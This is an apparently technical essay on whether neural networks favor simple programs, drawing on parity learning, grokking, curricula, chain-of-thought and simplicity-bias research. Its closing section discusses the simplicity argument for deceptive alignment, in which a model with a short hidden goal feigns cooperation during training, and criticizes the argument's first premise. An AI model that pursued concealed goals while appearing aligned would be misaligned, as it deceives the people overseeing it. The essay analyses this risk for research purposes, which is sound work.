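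A network takes about 3,100 passes to memorize the table if the table fills half of its capacity, and about 15 if it fills 2%. Small networks learned the rule before they had time to memorize the table, so they generalized without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize it. Larger networks memorized first and generalized later, which is called grokking. Across ten prime moduli, the network size at which memorizing the table and learning the rule took equally long predicted the size at which consistent grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.99, though the prediction was typically about 48% too high.

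So for these tasks, a larger network is more likely to start with a lookup table, because it memorizes faster. But Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary text began to generalize only once the data exceeded their capacity. The results may differ because text differs from arithmetic, and neither shows how a large language model would treat a particular short rule in its data.

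The choice of optimizer can also matter. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) found grokking on a transformer-style benchmark of addition modulo 97 in all three runs with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Plain SGD with the same settings stayed near chance even on the training data, although the paper tried only one configuration.

### When it does not

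Networks sometimes memorize a table of answers without learning the rule, even when the rule is about as short as one they do learn. Power and colleagues' networks generalized on x² + xy + y² modulo 97, but only memorized the training examples for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of all equations. The programs for the two functions differ by a few characters. Training was limited to 100,000 steps, so a longer run might have succeeded.

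Neural networks sometimes learn sparse parities quickly and sometimes only after a long plateau. With three relevant bits out of 20, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* finds no delay, since training and test accuracy both reach 99% within 100 steps. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) trained two-layer networks on parities over 2 of 400 bits, 3 of 100 and 4 of 50. With plain SGD, test error plateaued for a long time before the networks grokked. With a variant that evens out the speed of learning in different directions, they grokked within a few passes through the data.

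Each of those three parities is one of 80,000 to 230,000 candidates, whereas a parity over 10 of 100 bits is one of 17 trillion. Once the network has fitted its table, the loss on the training examples is close to zero, and so is the part of the gradient that depends on the labels. Weight decay still penalizes the table, but it doesn't indicate which ten bits matter. The rule can replace the table only if the network has already begun to learn the rule, and there is no sign that it ever does for this parity.

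## What makes a hard short rule learnable?

Gradient descent can start learning a rule when getting part of it right lowers the error. For a parity over uniform random bits, getting only part of the rule right doesn't lower the error. Changing the labels, the inputs or the format of the examples can make a partly correct rule reduce the error, and ordinary networks then learn parities that they otherwise fail to learn.

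### Targets with intermediate steps

Suppose that only three of n bits matter, and compare two targets:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Both targets have degree 3 and depend on the same bits, and a network whose kernel stays fixed needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either one. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) prove in *The merged-staircase property* that a two-layer network whose hidden units change during training, and which sees each example once, can learn the second target, but not the first, from on the order of n examples.

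To see why, take one hidden unit with weights w. The part of the slope for weight i that depends on the target h is proportional to

average of h(x) · xᵢ · σ′(w·x),

where σ′(w·x) is the slope of the unit's response at its current weighted sum. While the weights are small, σ′ is nearly constant, so what matters is the average of h(x)xᵢ. For the second target, that is 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other bit, so the weight on x₁ grows. Once it is large, σ′ varies with x₁, and the slope for the second weight picks up a multiple of the average of h(x)x₁x₂, which is also 1. The third bit follows in the same way. For x₁x₂x₃ alone, the averages at the first stage are all zero.

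The second target has what the paper calls the merged-staircase property, meaning that the parities in its Fourier expansion can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ also has this property, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't. The property is necessary for learning from order n examples in this setting, and sufficient except for some special choices of the coefficients.

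In a follow-up, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, allow larger steps. A function's leap is the smallest number L for which some ordering of its parities adds at most L new bits at a time. A staircase has leap 1, and a k-sparse parity has leap k. They conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need about

n^(L − 1) steps, or n if that is larger,

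on fresh examples, up to logarithmic factors and with the number of relevant bits held fixed. For a single parity, this is the n^(k − 1) from earlier. They prove a version for two-layer networks on certain functions of Gaussian inputs, with the layers trained one at a time.

They also trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100 bits, with the target

x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄.

The error fell in stages separated by plateaus as the network learned one term after another. The largest leap here is 5, so the formula gives about 100⁴, or 10⁸, steps, compared with 10²⁶ for the 14-bit parity alone.

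A function with a longer description can be easier to learn. Specifying a 10-sparse parity on 100 bits takes about 44 bits. Specifying the full staircase that ends in that parity takes about 22 more, because the order of the ten positions matters too. Yet the conjectured number of steps falls from order 10¹⁸ for the parity to order 100 for the staircase (times constants that may be large for ten relevant bits).

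These counts assume that SGD never sees an example twice. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using the same batch twice overcomes the leap limit for many functions, though symmetric functions are among the exceptions. The first pass moves the weights by an amount that depends on the label y, so the slopes on the second pass contain y² as well as y. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, no single bit correlates with y, but y² = 2 + 2x₄, so x₄ correlates with y². This doesn't help with a single parity, because its y² is always 1. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about n^(L/2) examples when it reuses them, which for a parity is the n^(k/2) mentioned earlier, or 10¹⁰ for a 10-sparse parity on 100 bits.

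### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

The labels can stay exactly as they are if the inputs change. Suppose that the bits are still independent but each has mean μ, so that it equals +1 with probability (1 + μ)/2. The product of j different bits then averages μʲ. As in the calculation of the Fourier gap, a k-bit parity times a single bit is a parity of k − 1 bits if that bit belongs to the subset, and of k + 1 bits otherwise. The correlation between one bit and the label is therefore

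μ^(k − 1) inside the subset and μ^(k + 1) outside it.

For a 10-sparse parity on 100 bits, a learner could measure all 100 correlations and put the cutoff halfway between these two values:

| Mean of each bit | Correlation inside | Correlation outside | Examples needed to find all ten positions with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | This method never works |
| 0.5 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | About 26 million |
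| 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.314 | About 9,000 |
| 0.98 | 0.834 | 0.801 | About 18,000 |

Gradient descent computes averages like those in the table, so a network can use them too. The gap between inside and outside is widest when μ² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), or μ ≈ 0.905 here.

Uniform bits are an unusually hard case. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) reports that, for any fixed k, functions that depend on k bits are efficiently learnable at all but finitely many values of the bias. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves a similar result for biases drawn at random.

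A network trained only on biased strings might do badly on uniform ones, so it helps to mix the two. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies data in which most strings are uniform and a small fraction are sparse, meaning that nearly all of their bits are +1. It compares training in random order with a curriculum that starts with the sparse strings and then uses all the data. The sparse strings can be identified by counting their −1s, without knowing the hidden subset.

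The order of the training examples alone can provably make a difference. If the fraction of sparse examples is below about n⁻⁴ and k is fixed and at least 6, a two-layer network with the curriculum learns the parity in on the order of n steps, up to logarithmic factors. Without the curriculum, no fully connected network of similar size learns it in fewer than on the order of n² steps. The lower bound holds for training with noisy gradients, and the upper bound holds for training the layers separately with a special loss.

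The experiments used ordinary training, with all four hidden layers learning at once. The target was a parity over 5 of 100 bits, and the sparse strings had μ = 0.98, or one −1 on average. When sparse strings were very rare, training in random order took about a million examples, the same as with purely uniform data. The curriculum reduced the number of examples most when 1% of the strings were sparse. It also made the size of the parity matter much less, and 100,000 examples were enough for every parity tested in that comparison. But when half of the strings were sparse, the curriculum took more steps than random order. It hardly helped with ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂⋯x₆), where the sparse strings mostly help with the lower-degree term.

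*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that training on the test distribution is not always best, even when the learner is the best efficient one for each training distribution. Some classes of functions can be learned from a different distribution but not from the test distribution.

### Showing the intermediate answers

Examples can also include the steps of the calculation. Call the ten relevant bits b₁ to b₁₀, and record the running products:

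p₂ = b₁b₂, p₃ = p₂b₃, …, p₁₀ = p₉b₁₀.

The parity of ten positions can be computed in nine steps, each of which takes the parity of only two values. A learner that sees the result of every step has to find which two of the available values give the next one. The last step has the most candidates, with 108 values and 5,778 pairs. The nine searches together cover about 48,000 pairs, compared with 17 trillion subsets of ten positions.

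In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that intermediate answers help gradient descent learn parities over half of n bits, computed as a tree of two-bit steps. A simple recurrent network needs only polynomially many updates in n if the training sequences include these answers, whereas full gradient descent needs exponentially many without them. During training the network is given the correct earlier answers, but on a test it uses its own. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, so a hundred steps with 0.01% errors give at most 1%.

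They also tested a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model. On 32-bit strings, it learned nothing in over two million training steps without intermediate answers, but it learned the task easily with them.

Their theorem extends to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, provided the learner sees the output of each logic gate as an intermediate answer. That includes pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can learn from inputs and final outputs alone. They become learnable because the intermediate answers reveal the key. AES, for example, begins by adding the key to the input bit by bit, so one example that shows the result of this step is enough to recover the key.

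Very simple networks can learn this way. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studies predictors that choose each new symbol by a weighted vote over all the previous ones. One vote can't compute a parity, but a few in a row can. Write the bits as zeros and ones, let s be the number of ones among the ten relevant bits, and compute

- c₈ = 1 if s ≥ 8, and 0 otherwise
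- c₄ = 1 if s − 8c₈ ≥ 4, and 0 otherwise
- c₂ = 1 if s − 8c₈ − 4c₄ ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise
- c₁ = 1 if s − 8c₈ − 4c₄ − 2c₂ ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

These are the binary digits of s, and the last digit is the parity. Each line is a threshold function of the inputs and the earlier answers, and threshold functions are easy to learn. Parity over n bits needs only about log₂ n such lines.

Malach calls the number of intermediate symbols the length complexity and shows that using fewer symbols can require more computation. If each step may be a parity over up to k bits, about n/k steps are enough to compute any parity on n bits, but the time a statistical query learner needs for each step grows exponentially with k. Malach also trained an attention-free network with 775 million weights on four-digit multiplication with the working written out. It got 96.9% of whole products right, while the transformers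 described earlier that were trained only on the answers got about 1%.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single update, from slightly more than n² examples, if it is given the correct earlier answers at each step. The product of a step's answer and two candidate inputs is always 1 for the right pair and averages about zero for a wrong pair, so the first gradient points to the right pairs. If the network has to use its own earlier answers during training, log₂ k updates are enough, as long as a filter blocks later steps until the earlier ones work. The transformer has a fixed layer that turns a sum of two bits into their parity, so it only has to learn which bits to combine.

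In experiments with 64-bit strings and 100,000 examples, the same network stayed at chance on a parity over 32 bits when trained only on final answers. It solved the task when given the correct earlier answers or when using the filter. When trained on intermediate labels but using its own unfiltered answers for later steps, it learned some steps but never got the final one right.

### Why the steps save computation more than examples

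*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for rules with short descriptions, the extra information in intermediate answers doesn't change the bound on the number of examples. It considers a rule F that produces one symbol at a time and is applied T times, with the last symbol as the answer. If F comes from a finite set of candidates, the bound for short programs from the first section applies, up to a factor of 2. This bound depends on the number of candidates but not on T, and it holds whether or not the learner sees the intermediate symbols.

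Learning can be computationally harder when the learner sees only the last symbol of the chain instead of every symbol. A learner that sees every symbol only has to find a rule that predicts each next symbol correctly, which is feasible for the whole chain whenever it is feasible for a single step. A learner that sees only the last symbol has to find a rule that gives the right answers after being applied T times, which can be intractable even when the single-step problem is easy.

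For some infinite classes, seeing the steps also reduces the number of examples needed. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Learning from final answers alone can require a number of examples proportional to T times the VC dimension, while a number proportional to the VC dimension times log T is enough when the steps are visible.

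Different kinds of help can also interfere with each other. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) finds that on biased bits, a one-layer transformer can learn a k-sparse parity in one update without intermediate answers. But the same bias makes Kim and Suzuki's step-by-step training worse, and the strongest bias makes it fail. Their method relies on wrong pairs averaging to about zero, which they don't when the bits are biased. It also tolerates errors in only about one in k of the worked examples.

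### Rewarding only the final answer

Language models often learn to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nobody has to check the steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of training on the full parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training sequences contained all the running products, and the rest contained only the answer. After ordinary training on millions of sequences, a transformer that always picked the most likely next symbol gave short answers, and its accuracy stayed near 50%. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% almost immediately, while its responses grew from 1 symbol to 50.

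The transformer had already learned both formats. It wrote out the steps correctly with probability p, about the same as their share of the training data, and otherwise guessed. Half of the guesses are right by luck, so if training continues only on correct responses, the share of long ones becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

The odds of a long response therefore double in each round. After writing x₁, the transformer continues with probability proportional to p and stops with probability proportional to (1 − p)/2, so long responses become its first choice once p exceeds 1/3. This takes one round if p starts at 25% and six if it starts at 1%.

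Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simpler model and a reward that also checks the steps. The total training needed is polynomial in the number of bits as long as worked examples aren't exponentially rare. If there are none, doubling the odds has no effect. In their experiments, reinforcement learning also failed in some runs where it started too early. On seven-digit multiplication with 10% worked examples, the transformer never learned the steps in three attempts, so reinforcement learning could not reinforce them.

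Easy problems can sometimes take the place of worked examples. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task where the input lists the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and the answer is the end of the chain that contains it. Under standard assumptions, no transformer of fixed depth can answer in one step for all chain lengths, so here intermediate steps also affect what the network can express. (For parity they only affect what training finds.)

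Their one-layer transformer is trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, without worked solutions. If enough training problems start near the end of a chain, it learns in polynomial time to follow the links one by one, and it also solves problems with more links to follow. If the share of these easy problems shrinks to zero, its behavior barely changes even after exponentially long training.

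*Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that fully connected networks learned noisy parities when trained on a sequence of distributions. It also reports that training on a single mixture of answers of different lengths can make such hard tasks learnable without reinforcement learning.

### One function, several costs

A 10-sparse parity on 100 bits has a description of about 44 bits, whatever data the learner receives. The cost of learning it depends on those data:

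| Training data | What learning takes |
|---|---|
| Uniform strings and labels | Order 10¹⁸ steps of SGD on fresh examples, by the leap conjecture |
| Strings whose bits have mean 0.9, and labels | About 9,000 examples to find the ten positions |
| Uniform strings, labels and running products | Nine searches over about 5,000 pairs each |
| Strings that the learner chooses, and labels | 101 labels |

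For the last row, the learner asks for the label of one string, flips each of its 100 bits in turn, and notes which flips change the label. So anyone claiming that a function is hard to learn has to specify the data as well as the network and its training.

Helpful data don't always contain the answer. Running products do, because whoever writes them has to know which ten bits count. Biased strings don't, because the bias is the same whichever bits count, and neither do strings that the learner chooses. But changing only the inputs doesn't help with a secure pseudorandom function, where the data would have to reveal something about the key or the steps of the calculation.

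## Does the evidence that networks prefer short programs survive these cases?

Networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complex ones, and training tends to find simple functions too. These results are still valid, but they support a narrower claim than "networks prefer short programs".

### What random weights compute

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis drew 100 million random settings of the weights for a network with 7 input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output bit. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network can apparently express nearly all of them, since training fitted every one of 1,000 functions picked at random. Some functions came up many times in the 100 million draws, whereas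 if all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats.

To measure complexity, they wrote a function's 128 outputs as a string and applied a compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It cuts the string into pieces from left to right, ending each piece as soon as it differs from everything that came before. A repetitive string gives few pieces and a low score. The likelier a function was, the lower its score tended to be, and the probabilities stayed below a limit of the form

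P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the fraction of random weight settings that compute f, and K(f) is the compression score, used as a proxy for description length. The fit gave a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same pattern with several other measures of complexity.

They also trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. They compared it with a learner that picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, and so does no better than guessing on the other inputs. The network did much better, except when the target function was close to the maximum complexity.

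Other properties of the network could have caused this success, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the preference for simple functions directly. They used a ten-layer network with S-shaped units, whose preference weakens as the starting weights get larger. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, a random network was about as likely to have a high score as a low one. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions with score K, so the probability of each one must shrink roughly like 2⁻ᴷ. With a standard deviation of 8, complex functions dominated, and the trained network did much worse on simple targets. Yet even this network gave the simplest functions an estimated 10²⁵ times the average probability. A network can therefore have an enormous preference for simple functions and still overfit, because complex functions so greatly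 outnumber simple ones.

Larger starting weights also hurt fully connected networks on two standard image sets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that a preference for some kind of simplicity helps networks generalize. The strength of that preference depends on how the network is built and initialized, as Teney and colleagues' experiments also showed.

### Why the bound runs one way

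The bound has a theoretical basis in a result of algorithmic information theory called the coding theorem. Suppose that each weight has finitely many possible values. A short program can then go through all settings of the weights, work out how often each function occurs, and give frequent functions short code words. A standard code gives f a word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The program and the code word together describe f, so

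K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c,

where K(f) is now the true description length and c covers the description of the network and the coding procedure. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f)). A likely function must therefore have a short description, up to the constant c. This isn't specific to networks that learn well. The same proof works for a network that can compute only constant functions.

The coding theorem also has a converse, but only for a universal computer, one that can run any program. If we feed it random bits, it runs the shortest program for f with probability 2^(−K(f)), so it outputs f with at least that probability. Random weights are not random program text, so a function with a short program is not guaranteed to occupy a large region of weight space.

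Even if few settings of the weights compute a function, it may have a short description that doesn't mention weights. Some people overlook this when they argue for the converse. They reason that describing such a function must require specifying nearly all the weights, so it must be complex.

The program `sum(x[:500])%2` computes the parity of the first 500 of 1,000 bits. Typing 14 characters at random from a set of 128 would produce it with probability 2⁻⁹⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. A fully connected network whose first-layer weights are drawn independently from one distribution is, by symmetry, equally likely to compute the parity of any 500 of the bits. There are 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ such subsets and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so each parity has a probability below 4 × 10⁻³⁰⁰, however many layers or units the network has.

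Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, give smaller examples of outputs that are simple but improbable. One concerns a single unit with seven inputs. Compare two functions that each return 1 on exactly two inputs:

- 1000000 and 0100000
- 1000000 and 0111111

The two functions have similar compression scores, but random weights produce the one that returns 1 on 0111111 much less often. That input shares ones with many others, so a unit that returns 1 on it will usually return 1 on some of them too. Another example is a machine with five internal states that turns one string of bits into another. It rarely prints a row of zeros followed by equally many ones, because it has too little memory to count them.

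In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) found simple outputs with low probability in essentially every system they considered, including models of RNA folding, random polynomials and neural networks. Some simple outputs were impossible.

Random sampling gives little idea of how many simple functions lie far below the bound. Dingle and colleagues show that outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a total probability of at most about 2^(1 − Δ), up to a constant factor, which is 0.2% for Δ = 10. Random draws therefore land close to the bound nearly every time, however many simple functions lie far below it. A sample of 100 million networks also can't measure probabilities far below 10⁻⁸, and Valle Pérez and colleagues omitted functions that appeared only once from their plots.

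### How parity scores

The compression score is the number of pieces times the logarithm of the string's length, averaged over reading the string forward and backward. For 128 outputs, that logarithm is 7. A string of identical outputs is a special case and scores 7. Working through the formula by hand for some seven-bit functions, and applying the fitted bound, gives the following:

| Function | Python | Program length, at 7 bits per character | Compression score | Upper bound on probability |
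|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | `0` | 7 | 7 | 0.16 |
| First bit | `x[0]` | 28 | 21 | 0.004 |
| Majority | `sum(x)>3` | 56 | 70 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Parity | `sum(x)%2` | 56 | 91 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Typical random function | a table of 128 bits | more than 128 | about 150 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

Majority and parity have equally long programs, but the complexity measure gives parity a clearly higher score. If the fitted bound is right, we would expect parity to appear at most 0.004 times in 100 million draws, so its absence from such a sample wouldn't contradict the bound. But the expected count is this low because the measure treats parity as fairly complex, not because parity has a long program.

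The mismatch grows with the number of inputs. Each extra input bit adds two pieces to parity's string, so on 100 bits its score would be 199 × 100, or 19,900, while the program stays at eight characters. A typical function on 100 bits scores far higher than 19,900, so the compression method does detect a lot of parity's regularity. But the bound has the score in an exponent, so using 19,900 instead of 56 changes it enormously.

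Parity looks even less simple on other measures. Valle Pérez and colleagues also used the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when zeros and ones are equally common. Parity and a function that returns its first input bit both get the highest possible value. *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* describes a scale from 0 to 1 on which random functions score about 0.5, and it uses parity as the starting point for generating functions that score higher. On this scale, parity is more complex than a random table, even though it has an eight-character program.

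The choice of measure can also matter for other simple functions. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) compared five measures of string complexity, sampling equally from every level of complexity. It found differences between the measures at low and intermediate complexity that ordinary random sampling misses, because nearly all random strings are complex. Changing the measure wouldn't help with pseudorandom functions, because no efficient compressor can shorten their outputs much without the key.

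The experiments show most directly that networks favor functions whose output tables compress well under a particular compressor. Many of these functions have short programs, but a function with a short program can still have a table that compresses poorly.

### Four claims about simplicity

"Networks prefer short programs" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs:

| Claim | Assessment |
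|---|---|
| Functions that random weights often compute have short descriptions | Well supported, by a proof (up to a constant) and by experiments |
| Functions with short descriptions are likely under random weights | False |
| Training picks the shortest function that fits the data | False |
| Ranking functions by description length predicts which ones a network learns | Somewhat true on average, unreliable for a given function |

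A learner that always picked the shortest function would learn the same function whenever it was trained on the same data. Mingard and colleagues trained a network from 1,000 random starting points and got many different functions that all fitted the training set. With small starting weights, the most common function was usually simpler than the target by the compression measure. Singhal and colleagues' transformer is a clearer counterexample, since it memorized 100,000 labels that a short parity program could have produced.

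In four systems that aren't neural networks, Alaskandarani and Dingle measured how well complexity predicts which of two outputs is more probable. They guessed that the output with the lower compression score was more probable. This was right 78% to 82% of the time when random inputs generated the pairs, and 63% to 80% of the time when they drew pairs evenly from the outputs they had observed. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the score is informative but often wrong.

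Networks show a similar average trend. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that, for targets with higher scores, networks needed more training steps and made more errors on new inputs. But parities are harder to learn than this trend would predict from the length of their programs, and weighted votes with arbitrary weights are easier.

### Does SGD behave like a Bayesian learner?

The random-weight results describe networks before training. To connect them to trained networks, Mingard and colleagues treat P(f) as a Bayesian prior, the probability assigned to each function before seeing any data. A Bayesian learner then rules out every function that gets a training label wrong and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. In principle, we could sample from the remaining functions by drawing random weights repeatedly until a network fits all the data.

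Mingard and colleagues used this idea to predict the complexity of the functions that SGD finds. If f is wrong on a fraction ε(f) of inputs, it fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε(f))ᵐ. So averaged over training sets, its probability after training should be roughly proportional to

P(f) · (1 − ε(f))ᵐ.

They grouped functions by compression score and compared this prediction with networks trained by a variant of SGD. The prediction matched the main trends for three targets and several training-set sizes, with both small and large starting weights. They also cite *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle Pérez, Skalse and Louis, 2021), which found that the two distributions approximately agree on many data sets and architectures.

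SGD and random sampling find much the same functions, which is impressive because they work so differently. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' experiments, the number of SGD training steps grew nearly linearly with the target's complexity, while the time for random sampling would grow exponentially.

It can't do this for every function, though. *The subset parity learning problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses parity to argue that SGD is not an ideal Bayesian learner, and concludes that SGD is "not weak, but also not optimal".

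We can estimate how large the difference is. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem by David McAllester about the functions that fit m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of these functions, weighted by their prior probabilities, is at most

(ln(1/P(U)) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln m + 1) / m,

where P(U) is their total prior probability. Since the true function always fits, P(U) is at least P(f).

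The ten-unit network from the first section, which can express a 10-sparse parity on 100 bits, has about 1,000 weights. If each must be right to about ten binary digits, P(f) is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. With δ = 0.01 and 100,000 examples, the number Singhal and colleagues gave their transformer, the bound on the error is about 7%. So an exact Bayesian learner would predict this parity well from that many examples, even though random weights almost never compute it. Gradient descent would need far more examples, for the reasons given earlier.

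The post overstates the impossibility result by saying that SGD fails with any batch size and any initialization, because Abbe and Sandon's specially built networks learn parities when trained on one example at a time. The evidence that SGD and Bayesian learning disagree is much stronger for ordinary random initializations.

How much this matters for language models is uncertain. The post suggests that if their training involves problems like parity, they probably reach general solutions through easier intermediate skills, and that these solutions may not be the most efficient. A footnote acknowledges that ordinary training may not require solving such problems, and says that treating SGD as Bayesian is reasonable for simple behaviors or within a single basin of the loss.

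Both sets of results can be right because they cover different functions. The close agreement comes from small problems and image data, where SGD easily finds good solutions. On hidden parities and pseudorandom functions, a Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power would succeed, but SGD gets no useful signal.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) defends the more ambitious hypothesis that deep learning is a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. The model for this is Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian learner that considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight. Solomonoff induction needs unlimited computation, but Furman suggests that gradient descent does something functionally similar with a feasible amount.

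A "program" here means a solution built from simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. Furman's main evidence comes from researchers who have looked inside trained networks. Besides the networks that grok modular addition, Furman discusses InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its units responds to dog heads and receives strong input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also reuses parts, so the same edge detectors help it recognize wheels, faces and buildings.

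Furman also argues that the hypothesis explains why the same network can generalize from real labels yet memorize random ones. A search that favors simple programs would find a useful program for the real labels but only a lookup table for the random ones.

This is good evidence that networks can learn solutions made of reusable parts, but it doesn't show that they find the shortest ones. A classifier for a thousand kinds of object, with detectors for fur and snouts, is not a short program. In a comment below the post, Furman distinguishes a network's "effective program" from the function it computes. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways can respond differently to further training. On this view, what gradient descent can reach next depends on the network's current mechanism, whereas a function's description length is the length of the shortest of all programs that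 compute it.

The hypothesis also has to explain how gradient descent searches so efficiently when the number of candidate programs doubles with every bit of length. Furman suggests, in what the post describes as a "speculative and imprecise" answer, that programs that share parts may lie close together in weight space, with simpler programs on the way to more complex ones. Gradient descent could then build a program gradually instead of testing complete programs one by one.

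In the comments, Furman accepts that pseudorandom functions and parities are easy for a Bayesian learner and hard for SGD. Furman thinks there is a good chance that a Bayesian account provides about 80% of the explanation. But Furman also thinks a full account has to include how training proceeds, and cites as an example the work on leaps, where what a network learns early affects what it can learn later.

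The idea of paths between programs is consistent with the earlier results on staircases, whose lower-degree terms give gradient descent a path that a parity alone lacks. But if paths determine what gradient descent finds, it favors programs it can build in steps that each reduce the error, and these need not be the shortest programs that fit the data.

Such a preference could still explain why networks generalize on real tasks, as long as those tasks are made of parts that are useful on their own. Alaskandarani and Dingle raise a similar issue about the random-weight results. Networks and natural processes may both favor simple functions, but each is likely to produce only some of them, and these may not be the same ones.

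## Which premise fails in the argument that training favors goals with short descriptions?

The simplicity argument for scheming needs more than a preference for short programs, because it also makes assumptions about goals. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considers models whose training was so varied that they all fully understand what their developers want. Some of them care about it, while others only go along with it so that they can pursue a different goal later. Both kinds behave the same way in training, so which one we get depends on what the training process tends to produce. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

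1. Training favors models whose algorithm has a short description.
2. Models that do equally well in training need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so their descriptions differ mainly in the goal.
3. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so the shortest such goal is shorter than the one the developers intended.
4. Therefore, training favors schemers.

For the second premise, Hubinger treats a model's description as a sum:

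length of the whole = world model + planning procedure + goal.

A model that shares its developers' aim has to include a description of that aim, or at least of where to find it in the world model. That description gets longer as the aim gets more complicated. A schemer's goal can stay as short as "gold coins, over the long term", so if the developers' aim is complicated enough, the schemer has the shorter description.

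### Code length or parameters

In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith separates two meanings of "simple": the length of an algorithm's code, as in premise 1, and the number of parameters (weights) the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses the second, which doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. The reason for premise 1 that Carlsmith finds most convincing is also based on parameter count: an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks, which should raise the model's reward.

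A 10-sparse parity is simpler than a table of its training labels in both senses, but Singhal and colleagues' transformer memorized the table instead of learning the parity. The parity needs only about 1,000 weights, while the table for their largest run would need tens of thousands.

This isn't a fair test of Carlsmith's reason, though. The transformer had 75 million weights and a single task, so using fewer weights had no benefit. It matters more for a language model with a great deal to learn, but even then, it makes a difference only if training can reach the smaller solution.

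### The first premise

Premise 1 is false as a rule without exceptions. Parity is one counterexample, and secure ciphers would be another for every efficient training procedure. In less extreme cases, putting spaces between digits or changing the number base determined whether transformers could learn multiplication and the Collatz map, even though these changes barely affect the length of a program.

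Hubinger's evidence for the premise is that networks grok arithmetic and that SGD finds mostly the same functions as randomly sampling weights. Both findings hold up, but neither shows a preference for short code. Networks that have grokked go back to a memorized lookup table if the training set shrinks enough, even though the rule still fits the data. The agreement between SGD and random sampling was found on small problems and image data.

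Hubinger also gives an example in which a network trains on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another, and always learns to sort by color instead of shape. Hubinger describes the color rule as "simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement", but those are two different properties. The color rule may well have both, while parity is simple but hard for gradient descent to implement.

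A defender can retreat to a weaker premise, that training favors shorter descriptions on average. The best theoretical support for this comes from Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. The theorem is about looped transformers, which apply the same layer over and over and can use as much memory as they need. Their weights are multiples of some fixed δ, up to a maximum size. For a function f with description length K(f), the smallest possible sum of squared weights, divided by δ², approaches

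K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows, in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1.

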